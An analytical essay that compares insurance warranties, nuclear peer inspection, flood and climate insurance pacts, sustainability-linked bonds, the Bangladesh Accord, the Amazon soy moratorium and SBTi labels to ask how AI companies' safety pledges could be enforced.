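In an insurance contract, a warranty is a promise by the policyholder, often about a safety precaution. In the classic case, from 1786, a policy required a ship to leave Liverpool for the West Indies with at least 50 crew. It left with 46 and picked up six more within hours, while still in the fairly safe waters around Britain. The ship was later captured off the coast of Africa, and the court let the insurer refuse to pay. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission (2014), public bodies that recommend legal reforms, traced the modern rule on warranties to such decisions. Parliament wrote the rule into the Marine Insurance Act 1906, and the courts applied it to all kinds of insurance.

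Under that rule, any breach of a warranty released the insurer from every later claim, even if the breach hadn't made the loss more likely or the policyholder had put it right before the loss. Insurers could turn every answer on an application form into a warranty. In a 1922 case, a Glasgow furniture mover lost its cover because it had given the wrong parking place for a lorry, though it argued that the actual place was probably safer.

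Judges often read the contracts creatively to avoid such results. One factory inspected its sprinklers about 60 days late, found them working and later suffered storm damage. Its policy called the inspection a warranty and barred any claim after a breach, "whether it increases the risk or not". The judge decided that the term had only suspended cover until the inspection. In 2010, another judge let insurers refuse a claim for a nightclub fire, partly because the burglar alarm called an employee instead of a monitoring center. The club had never fixed the alarm, but a better one wouldn't have stopped the fire. In their final report, *Insurance Contract Law* (2014), the commissions took the courts' reluctance to apply the law consistently as a sign that the law was flawed.

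Insurers told the commissions that they didn't routinely use breaches irrelevant to the loss to avoid paying claims. Policyholders therefore depended on their insurer's goodwill. An AI pledge that required a company to stop all development after any lapse probably wouldn't be routinely enforced either. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late in the first year of its safety policy, and hardly anyone would have wanted it to stop development over that.

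A group of insurance lawyers defended the old rule by arguing that a company that doesn't inspect its sprinklers is probably neglecting other precautions. The commissions replied that people buy insurance partly because they make mistakes. The lawyers were right that a lapse can reveal wider neglect, but that is a better argument for a closer inspection or a higher premium than for refusing an unrelated claim.

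The reform took effect in 2016. A breach now suspends the insurer's liability until the policyholder fixes the problem. The insurer still needn't pay for a loss that results from something that happened during the suspension. A policyholder who breaks a term aimed at one kind of loss can still claim for another kind by showing that the breach couldn't have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. In an example from the official notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* (2015), the insurer should pay for flood damage to a building with the wrong window lock.

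The commissions illustrated their proposals with a yacht owner who pays the premium two weeks late, fits the wrong padlock and takes paying customers fishing, although the yacht is insured for pleasure use only. A storm damages the yacht during a fishing trip. The late payment no longer matters because the owner has made it, and the padlock is irrelevant to storm damage. But commercial use changes the whole risk, so the insurer can refuse the claim.

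The commissions rejected a rule that would have made insurers pay unless the breach had contributed to the loss. The rule would have led to expensive arguments about causes and worked badly for some terms. If a policy requires drivers to be over 21, the insurer shouldn't have to cover a 19-year-old's crash just because the driver's age didn't contribute to it.

The commissions also expected suspension to encourage compliance, because under the old rule a policyholder who broke a warranty couldn't restore the cover by fixing the breach. An AI pledge could likewise require a developer to withdraw a service while its safeguard is missing. Under such a pledge, Anthropic would have had to stop its contractors' chats as soon as it found that the biological-weapons filters weren't running, and could have resumed them once the filters were on.

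Businesses and their insurers can still agree to the harsher rule for a particular term if the contract makes the consequences clear. That seems right for the few safeguards whose failure nobody could repair.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every US operator has belonged to it since. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how it checks them:

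1. About every two years, 15 to 20 people inspect each plant. The team includes staff from other operators.
2. They compare the plant's work with standards that often go beyond the law, and watch its operators handle exercises in a simulator.
3. INPO grades the plant from 1, for excellent, to 5, for a substantially reduced margin of safety. It gives the grade to the chief executive in private.
4. The operator commits to specific corrections, and later inspectors check whether they worked.
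5. If the operator doesn't respond, INPO can take the matter to the company's board and eventually suspend its membership.

INPO had never suspended an operator by 2007, but suspension would have made it hard to get insurance. The industry's main property insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), is owned by its policyholders, who have authorized it to read INPO's inspection reports. NEIL checks them for anything that could make a plant uninsurable. INPO's grade also affects a plant's premium, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. An operator can therefore lose money over poor safety years before an accident, and save money by improving.

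In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants, or delay starting them, until they had solved particular safety problems. Its board consists entirely of executives from the companies it inspects, and they have evidently been willing to put pressure on one another, although a board like that would normally be a reason to doubt its independence.

The industry's record improved greatly. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median output was above 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

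These are INPO's own figures, and we can't tell from them how much of the improvement INPO caused. All the operators joined, so there is no comparison group, and government regulation also changed after Three Mile Island. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modeled INPO's effect and found that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

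The system has also missed problems. In 2002, the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was found to have seriously deteriorated. INPO blamed this partly on a weak safety culture, which its inspections are supposed to detect.

### Why nuclear operators put up with it

INPO had only 27 members in 2007, few enough for each to notice if another wasn't doing its share. Good safety also partly paid for itself. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

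Utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants in the 1950s because they couldn't get affordable insurance. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which clarified who was liable for an accident, required operators to carry insurance and provided government money for losses beyond that coverage. If an accident costs more than the damaged plant's own insurance covers, all operators must now contribute through "retrospective premiums".

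Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about government inspectors, calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and credits it with creating INPO. Fear of public opinion probably mattered too. The operators knew that one more accident could turn the country against all of them, even those that ran their plants well.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, backs up the oversight of the institute (INPO). If INPO learns of a defect that the law requires an operator to report, it must make sure the report reaches the NRC. King and Lenox also pointed to the case in which the NRC shut down a plant after INPO passed on its concerns.

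Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a government program for new kinds of reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Another hoped to join within the year, and an adviser to a third said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled how it would oversee very small reactors. The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, citing the industry's strong safety culture. If the new companies stay out of INPO's program and the NRC applies the same reasoning to them, nobody may inspect them as closely as INPO inspects the older plants.

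### Two promises by insurers

In 2000, the Association of British Insurers (ABI) agreed with the UK government that its members would keep offering flood cover to existing customers. In return, the government promised to pay for flood defenses, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton explains.

According to the University of Bristol's *Brinkmanship, flood insurance and science*, the promise covered only buildings from before 2009, and only if the yearly chance of flooding was below 1.3% or the authorities had committed to reducing it to that level within five years. People in the most exposed homes therefore had no guarantee if no defenses were planned. The final version, the UK government and ABI's *Revised Statement of Principles on the Provision of Flood Insurance*, ended on June 30, 2013.

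The agreement bound only companies that already insured flood-prone homes when they signed it. They charged customers in safer areas extra to subsidize the rest. A new insurer had no such subsidy to fund, so it could offer those safer customers a lower price. Insurance Journal (2011) reported the ABI's complaint that this had "grossly distorted" the market. Careful AI developers have the same complaint about rivals that sign no safety pledges.

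The fixed end date gave both sides a reason to negotiate. The ABI warned that 200,000 homes could lose their cover, and it extended the agreement by a month while talks continued. Defra's *Flood insurance agreement reached* announced a replacement with capped premiums. Under the new scheme, Flood Re, every household insurer in the UK pays a levy toward cover for high-risk homes. The levy is required by law, so a new insurer can't gain an advantage by staying out. It was planned to last at least 20 years, according to Local Government Lawyer. Insurers kept to the old terms while the government set up the scheme.

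The flood agreement was a fairly successful temporary promise. AI companies' White House commitments are also meant to last only until regulation replaces them, but they have no end date that would force anyone to negotiate.

The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance fared much worse. Its members, which included some of the world's largest insurers, promised to cut the greenhouse gas emissions of the activities they insured to net zero by 2050. Munich Re left in March 2023, citing "material" legal risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurers Quit Climate Club in Droves After Threats From GOP* (2023). In May, the attorneys general of 23 US states wrote to the members demanding documents about their commitments. They suggested that coordinating on climate policy might break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

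*Breakup of Insurers' Climate Coalition Driven by U.S. Regulation Fears* (Wilkes, 2023) reported that 12 of the 28 members, including Axa, which had chaired the alliance, left within about three weeks of the letter. Most members had left by the end of the year. Wilkes's sources attributed the rush to the states' role as the main regulators of insurance in America. The UN's environment agency likewise said that those leaving had significant US business, according to ESG Today's *Insurers Exit Net Zero Insurance Alliance as U.S. Political Pressure Builds*.

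The attorneys general had alleged a legal problem, and no court had ruled that there was one. But an insurer that left faced little beyond some criticism, while staying could have meant years of trouble with its regulators. AI companies that agreed among themselves to delay their models could face similar accusations. A government could remove that risk by setting the rule itself or by exempting such an agreement from antitrust law.

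### Bonds that cost more after a missed target

A company that borrows through a sustainability-linked bond chooses an environmental target and usually has to pay investors more interest if it misses. The standard increase is small, at 25 basis points, or a quarter of a percentage point. On a €1 billion bond paying 3%, it would raise the yearly interest from €30 million to €32.5 million.

The total depends on how long the company pays the higher rate. These invented examples all use a ten-year, €1 billion bond whose target the company misses.

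| Terms of the bond | Years at the higher rate | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 25 basis points, target due after year 5 | 5 | €12.5 million |
| 25 basis points, target due after year 9 | 1 | €2.5 million |
| 50 basis points, target due after year 9 | 1 | €5 million |
| 50 basis points, target due after year 9, company repays after year 8 | 0 | None |

The third bond has a tougher headline penalty than the first, but missing its target costs less than half as much. The company in the last row uses a call option, a right to repay the bond early, and so avoids the whole penalty unless the contract adds it to the repayment price.

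Ul Haq and Doumbia (2022), in *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, found that bonds whose interest rises after a missed target were more likely than other sustainability-linked bonds to have late target dates and call options. The larger the penalty, the more likely the target date was to be late. Companies with high carbon emissions were also more likely to use both features.

The finding about dates is hard to explain innocently, though an ambitious target may both take longer to reach and lead investors to want a larger penalty for missing it. The evidence on call options is weaker. Larger penalties didn't make them more common, and the options appeared mainly in bonds from companies with poor credit ratings, which often want the right to refinance if their credit improves. In either case, the pattern fits Cukierman and colleagues' work on commitment, which suggests that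 people look for easier terms when breaking a promise carries a larger penalty.

Some contracts also contain a revision clause. InvestmentNews' *ESG-linked bonds add clauses that let them escape financial penalties* describes terms that let a company adjust its targets after selling the bond.

The Italian energy company Enel, the largest corporate issuer of these bonds, did have to pay more interest. It had promised to emit no more than 148 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour generated in 2023, but emitted 160. Enel blamed the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. The interest rate still rose by 25 basis points on ten bonds worth about $11 billion. Before the result was known, a think tank estimated the cost at around $27 million a year, according to Euromoney's *An issuer missing its targets means that SLBs work*.

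Enel's contracts were strong where most AI pledges are weakest. They set a numerical target with a deadline, and Enel couldn't avoid the penalty by explaining that 2023 had been an exceptional year.

It is less clear that the penalty changed what Enel did. The company's emissions per kilowatt-hour were lower than in 2017 and the previous year, but it had other reasons to cut them. If meeting the target would have cost much more than the extra interest, Enel saved money by missing it. In the model of priced exits, such a penalty would be below the lower limit.

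The extra interest also goes to the bondholders, who earn more when the company misses its target, and does nothing for anyone harmed by the extra emissions. A bond tied to an AI company's safety record would have the same defect, and a slightly higher interest rate would be irrelevant after a catastrophe. Such a bond might work for smaller promises with clear dates, such as publishing a risk report on time or completing an outside security audit.

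### What AI insurers could enforce

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that lawmakers should make AI developers clearly liable for disasters and require them to buy insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to study the risks and encourage safer designs, though Trout doesn't expect them to replace regulators.

In November, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that AI exclusions were spreading through the general and professional liability policies that ordinary businesses buy. These exclusions protect insurers without making anyone safer. An insurer that excludes AI has no financial reason to check whether a developer keeps its promises.

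The largest risks may also be too big to insure. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

A limit on cover weakens the insurer's interest in safety. Suppose a disaster would cause $100 billion of damage and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year. A safeguard that halves that chance cuts the expected damage from $100 million to $50 million a year. But if the developer's policy pays at most $500 million, the safeguard cuts the insurer's expected payout by only $250,000 a year. The insurer would therefore be unlikely to offer a discount large enough to pay for the safeguard. Nuclear insurers also limit what they pay, which is one reason the operators' shared liability matters.

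*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that frontier AI companies insure one another against catastrophe through a mutual modeled on NEIL. The mutual could raise more money from investors through catastrophe bonds, and the rest of the industry could share any liability that would bankrupt the company responsible. Each developer would then have a financial reason to care how its rivals store their model weights and test their models.

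There are few enough frontier developers for a mutual to be possible, but they compete much more directly than the nuclear operators did in 1979. INPO's inspection teams include people from other operators, who read one another's procedures and share what they learn. Anthropic wouldn't let METR publish most of its best evidence about research speed because it could have helped competitors, so it is very unlikely to let OpenAI's engineers inspect its training runs. An AI mutual would probably need its own inspectors, with strict confidentiality rules.

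A mutual insurer would also need a way to make developers join. Careless companies would have the most to gain by staying out, because they would face the highest premiums and the most intrusive inspections. If the law required developers to hold catastrophe cover before releasing a frontier model, the mutual could suspend a developer's cover when a safeguard failed and restore it after an inspector confirmed the repair.

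## Industry pledges on factory safety, soy and climate targets

An insurer checks a policyholder's precautions to protect its own money. The people a safety promise protects have an even stronger reason to check it, but they usually can't act on a breach because the promise wasn't made to them. The Bangladesh Accord was an exception, a 2013 contract between clothing companies and trade unions on safety in the companies' supplier factories. Other retailers set up their own scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety.

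The table compares the two schemes with a pair of environmental pledges. Traders promised not to buy soy grown on newly cleared land in the Amazon, and companies promised to submit climate targets to the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks such targets.

| Pledge | Who could demand performance | Source of information independent of the company | Consequence of leaving or failing |
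|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | Two global union federations, through binding arbitration | The Accord's own inspectors, who published their findings | A brand could face an award enforceable in its home courts |
| Alliance | The member companies | Inspections under the Alliance, which its members governed | Expulsion and bad publicity |
| Soy moratorium | Nobody | Government satellite data and a yearly list of farms in breach | Bad publicity at first; by 2026, leaving protected a company's tax breaks |
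| SBTi commitments | Nobody | The SBTi's record of who had submitted a target | A public label |

### Garment factories in Bangladesh

On April 24, 2013, the Rana Plaza building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 garment workers. Many brands had been monitoring their suppliers for years before that. According to Clean Clothes Campaign, a labor rights group, Gap helped draft an earlier binding agreement but refused to sign it, and in October 2012 chose monitoring that it controlled instead.

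After the Rana Plaza factory collapse, about 200 brands from over 20 countries signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*, which covered more than 1,600 suppliers, according to Covington (2018), the law firm that represented the unions. A union or a brand could take a complaint to a steering committee, which had 21 days to decide it by majority vote. Either party could then appeal to binding arbitration, and a court in the losing company's home country could enforce the award.

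Brands had to stop buying from unsafe suppliers. They also had to agree on terms that let suppliers afford repairs, since a brand can demand a new fire door while paying too little to cover it. *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) credits these duties and the legal force behind them with changing how brands behaved.

The arbitration clause was loosely drafted. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II* (2013) warned that the committee's decisions might not be enforceable abroad, so a party might have to appeal to get a binding result. The post predicted that the parties would manage despite the clause's flaws.

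In 2016 unions brought arbitration cases against two brands under the Bangladesh Accord. They claimed that the brands hadn't made their suppliers meet repair deadlines or negotiated terms that made the repairs affordable, according to Just Style's *Record settlement reached in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*. One brand settled in December 2017. The other agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018). The remaining $300,000 went to the unions' fund for supply chain workers, according to LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018). The tribunal closed both cases in July 2018, after the brands had met all the terms.

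The $2 million is at most about $13,000 per factory, and the settlements kept the brands' names secret, which spared them the embarrassment that voluntary pledges rely on. But the unions had challenged the brands' own conduct, which factory inspections couldn't fix. An outsider with the same complaint about an Alliance member could only have publicized it.

Repairs under the Bangladesh Accord were slow. Its *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2016) shows that by February 2016, almost three years after the collapse, factories had fixed or reported fixing only a little over half of the problems in their approved repair plans. Anner found that by 2018 inspectors had identified 131,953 violations at 1,621 factories and verified that 97,235 of them (74%) had been fixed.

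The RMG Sustainability Council (2026), which has since taken over the inspections, had verified repairs for 81% of 156,325 findings at 1,773 factories by June 30, 2026. Inspectors had added 60,413 of those findings since the initial inspections, so the small increase in the percentage doesn't mean that repairs had stalled.

### What the Alliance achieved without unions

The Alliance's members, mostly North American retailers including Gap and Walmart, governed the scheme themselves, as chemical companies did with Responsible Care. Some companies had hesitated to sign the Accord because they feared litigation, according to Boston Global Forum's *Workplace Safety In Bangladesh (B)*. Cukierman and colleagues' work on commitment would predict this hesitation.

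The Alliance was a smaller scheme than the Accord. Headlines collected on Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh Accord reports on factories inspections* say that the Accord inspected 1,106 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards, and that two groups together inspected 1,700 factories. If the second group was the Alliance, it inspected roughly 600.

When the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs. Clean Clothes Campaign put the Accord's figure at 89% around that time. By these figures, the Alliance did at least as well as the Accord, although outsiders could enforce only the Accord.

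The comparison is weak, though. Each scheme decided what counted as a repair and cut off factories that refused to cooperate, which raised its average. Many factories also supplied members of both schemes, so some of the Alliance's progress may have come from pressure by the Accord. Labor groups complained in 2016 that the Alliance had rated factories that had missed important deadlines as on track. A fair test would compare similar factories that each belonged to only one scheme.

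The Bangladeshi authorities and factory owners also objected to the Accord's independence and wanted the inspections under national control. Clean Clothes Campaign argued that the government wasn't ready, and could find no information about 52 of the factories the government was supposed to oversee. Just Style reported that the Accord eventually made a deal with the factory owners' association to continue for a 281-day transition period. The inspections then passed to the Sustainability Council, whose board includes factory owners as well as brands and unions. The unions kept a binding agreement with the brands but lost some of their influence over the inspectors.

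### Soy from cleared rainforest

In May 2006 Greenpeace linked three American traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to the destruction of millions of hectares of Amazon forest. By July, two trade associations whose members handled about 90% of the region's soy had announced a two-year ban on buying soy from newly cleared land. They renewed the ban repeatedly and in 2016 extended it indefinitely.

A working group of traders, campaigners and government agencies ran the checks. Each year it mapped soy fields, compared the map with the government's satellite record of deforestation, and listed the farms that had planted soy on land cleared after a cutoff date. Traders had to consult the list before buying. Rausch reports in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium* that the monitoring covered 98% of the soy area by the 2018–19 season.

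The pact's first results looked very good. Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues (2015) found in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* that nearly 30% of the growth in soy fields in the two years before the pact came from clearing forest. By 2014 the figure was about 1%, although the area under soy had grown by 1.3 million hectares. In the Cerrado, a neighboring savanna that the pact didn't cover, between 11% and 23% of each year's soy expansion still replaced native vegetation.

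Gibbs and colleagues also found that at least 627 soy farms in the state of Mato Grosso had cleared forest illegally during the pact, while traders had excluded only 115 for breaking the pact. They took this as a sign that farmers respected the pact more than the law. But the pact was also easier to obey, because it covered only the part of a farm where soy grew. A farmer could clear forest for cattle on the same property and keep selling soy.

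Deforestation was already falling for other reasons, including stricter government enforcement. *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) isolated the pact's effect by comparing land suitable for soy with unsuitable land in both the Amazon and the Cerrado. The pact should have made a difference only on soy-suitable land in the Amazon. The paper estimated that the pact cut deforestation there by 35% over its first decade, with a margin of error of 16 points, and saved about 18,000 square kilometers of forest.

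They then tested which parts of the pact mattered, using data from Mato Grosso:

| Conditions on the land | Change in yearly deforestation |
|---|---|
| Pact applied, but no monitoring and no entry in the public property register | No significant change |
| Property registered, but outside the pact's reach | No significant change |
| Working group monitored the area | Fell by about 1.1 percentage points |
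| Pact applied and the owner had registered the property | Fell by about 1.2 percentage points |
| Both monitoring and registration under the pact | Fell by about 1.5 percentage points |

The threat of a boycott worked only where people could tell who had cleared the land, and a register had no effect without the boycott. Few studies of pledges separate the effects of information and consequences this well. Satellites can photograph a cleared field without the farmer's permission, but outsiders need the developer's permission to test an unreleased AI model, so an AI pledge would be harder to check in this way.

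Estimates of the total effect vary widely. Re Soil Foundation's *Corporate commitments alone can't stop soy-led deforestation* reports a study that found 2,300 square kilometers saved in ten years, about an eighth of Heilmayr and colleagues' central figure. Barros (2026), in *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF*, reports that soy growers have promoted a study that found no reduction, which academics dispute. The case for some effect seems strong because the pattern of deforestation closely followed the monitoring, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

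### How the soy pact ended

Growers objected that the pact was stricter than the law. Brazil's Forest Code generally lets Amazon landowners clear up to 20% of their property, whereas the traders refused soy from any land cleared after July 2008. (The original cutoff was July 2006. The later date matched the revised Forest Code and excused two years of clearing.) Politicians in several states took up the growers' complaint, and the pact came apart in about a year:

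- **December 2024:** A Supreme Court justice suspended a Mato Grosso law that withdrew tax incentives from companies with stricter environmental standards than the law required.
- **April 2025:** The justice reinstated the tax clause, with effect from January 1, 2026, as Fachin (2025), in *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT*, recounts.
- **August and September 2025:** Brazil's antitrust regulator suspended the pact, then allowed it to continue until the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Brazil Regulator Agrees to Keep Amazon Soy Ban Through 2025* (2025).
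- **January 2026:** The traders' association, Abiove, and the major traders withdrew.
- **August 12, 2026:** The full court upheld both the pact and the state laws that penalized its members.

Associated Press' *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land* reported state estimates that put the incentives at about 4 billion reais ($743.5 million) a year. A trader could have stayed in the pact and given up its share of the incentives. Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026) found that no company remained on the list of signatories by July.

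The state laws made complying more expensive, while the traders faced little more than criticism for leaving. That penalty was below the minimum set out in the theory of priced exits. Campaigners sat on the working group but had no contract to enforce. A contract like the Accord's might have delayed the exit, but it would have had to outweigh a very large tax bill and survive the antitrust case. The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance collapsed under similar pressure from US state officials.

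The court also ordered an end to the lawsuits and antitrust proceedings against the pact, according to The Brazilian Report's *The Supreme Court saved the Soy Moratorium. The traders had already left*. This removed the legal doubt but did not restore the tax breaks. *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium* (Sá Pessoa, 2026) reported that Abiove welcomed the ruling but spoke of the pact in the past tense. At the end of November, *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (Garattoni, 2026) still described the pact as abandoned.

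In *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026) project that the end of the moratorium will cause 1.4 million (±0.67 million) hectares of extra deforestation over ten years. Two of the researchers work for WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace, which helped run the pact and defended it in court. The team found no sign that the pact had lowered the prices farmers received. They also oppose a proposal to revive it with a 2020 cutoff date, because farmers who see the date move once may clear more forest in the hope that it will move again. An AI company that keeps relaxing a threshold as its models approach it would create the same expectation.

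Growers reply that official deforestation alerts fell by 37.5% between August 2025 and May 2026, as the pact was unraveling (Bouças, 2026, *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation*). Those alerts cover clearing for every purpose, and the traders were out of the pact for only the last few months of the period, so it is too early to tell who is right.

### A public label for missed climate deadlines

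The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) gave companies 24 months after making a commitment to submit a detailed target for it to check. It used to remove companies that missed the deadline from its public list without comment. According to S&P Global, the SBTi announced in November 2022 that it would instead keep these companies on the list and label them "commitment removed" after a six-month grace period.

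In March 2024 the SBTi removed the net-zero commitments of 239 companies, including Microsoft, Unilever and Procter & Gamble. More than 1,000 companies had made such pledges in response to its original call, according to illuminem's summary of a *Financial Times* report. Nearly 60% of the 239 still had nearer-term targets, as edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net-zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges* noted, so the removal of a commitment didn't mean a company had given up on cutting emissions.

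About half of the companies that answered an SBTi survey blamed the difficulty of dealing with emissions from their suppliers and from customers' use of their products, according to InvestMacro's *Companies are still committing to net-zero emissions* (2024). The SBTi had also made its standards stricter. Both obstacles are real, but a large company could have foreseen the difficulty with supplier and customer emissions when it signed.

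The label seems to have done the 239 companies little harm. Microsoft wrote in *On Science Based Targets Initiative's removal of net zero commitment* (2024) that the removal "in no way impacts" its pursuit of its goals, and pointed to the near-term target that the SBTi still recognized. A year later, only 17 of the 239 companies, or 7%, had won approval for their targets, according to a count by the media group Trellis reported in Reccessary's *Investigation finds SBTi no longer leading choice*. Some were waiting for the SBTi to revise its criteria, and others, such as the French retailer Carrefour, had chosen a different standard. If the label had seriously hurt sales or financing, more companies would presumably have hurried to remove it.

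The count doesn't show how many other companies met the deadline to avoid the label. Any effect of the label on emissions would be indirect, because it penalized companies for failing to submit a target, not for what they emitted. By contrast, a missed target on one of Enel's bonds raised the interest rate. The label also applied only to companies that had made a commitment, so competitors that had never made one kept a clean record.

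The AI companies that signed the Seoul commitments similarly promised to publish a safety framework by a fixed date. The governments that brokered the commitments could easily publish a list of companies that missed the deadline. The SBTi's experience suggests that such a list would make broken promises easier to see, but that many companies would remain on it.
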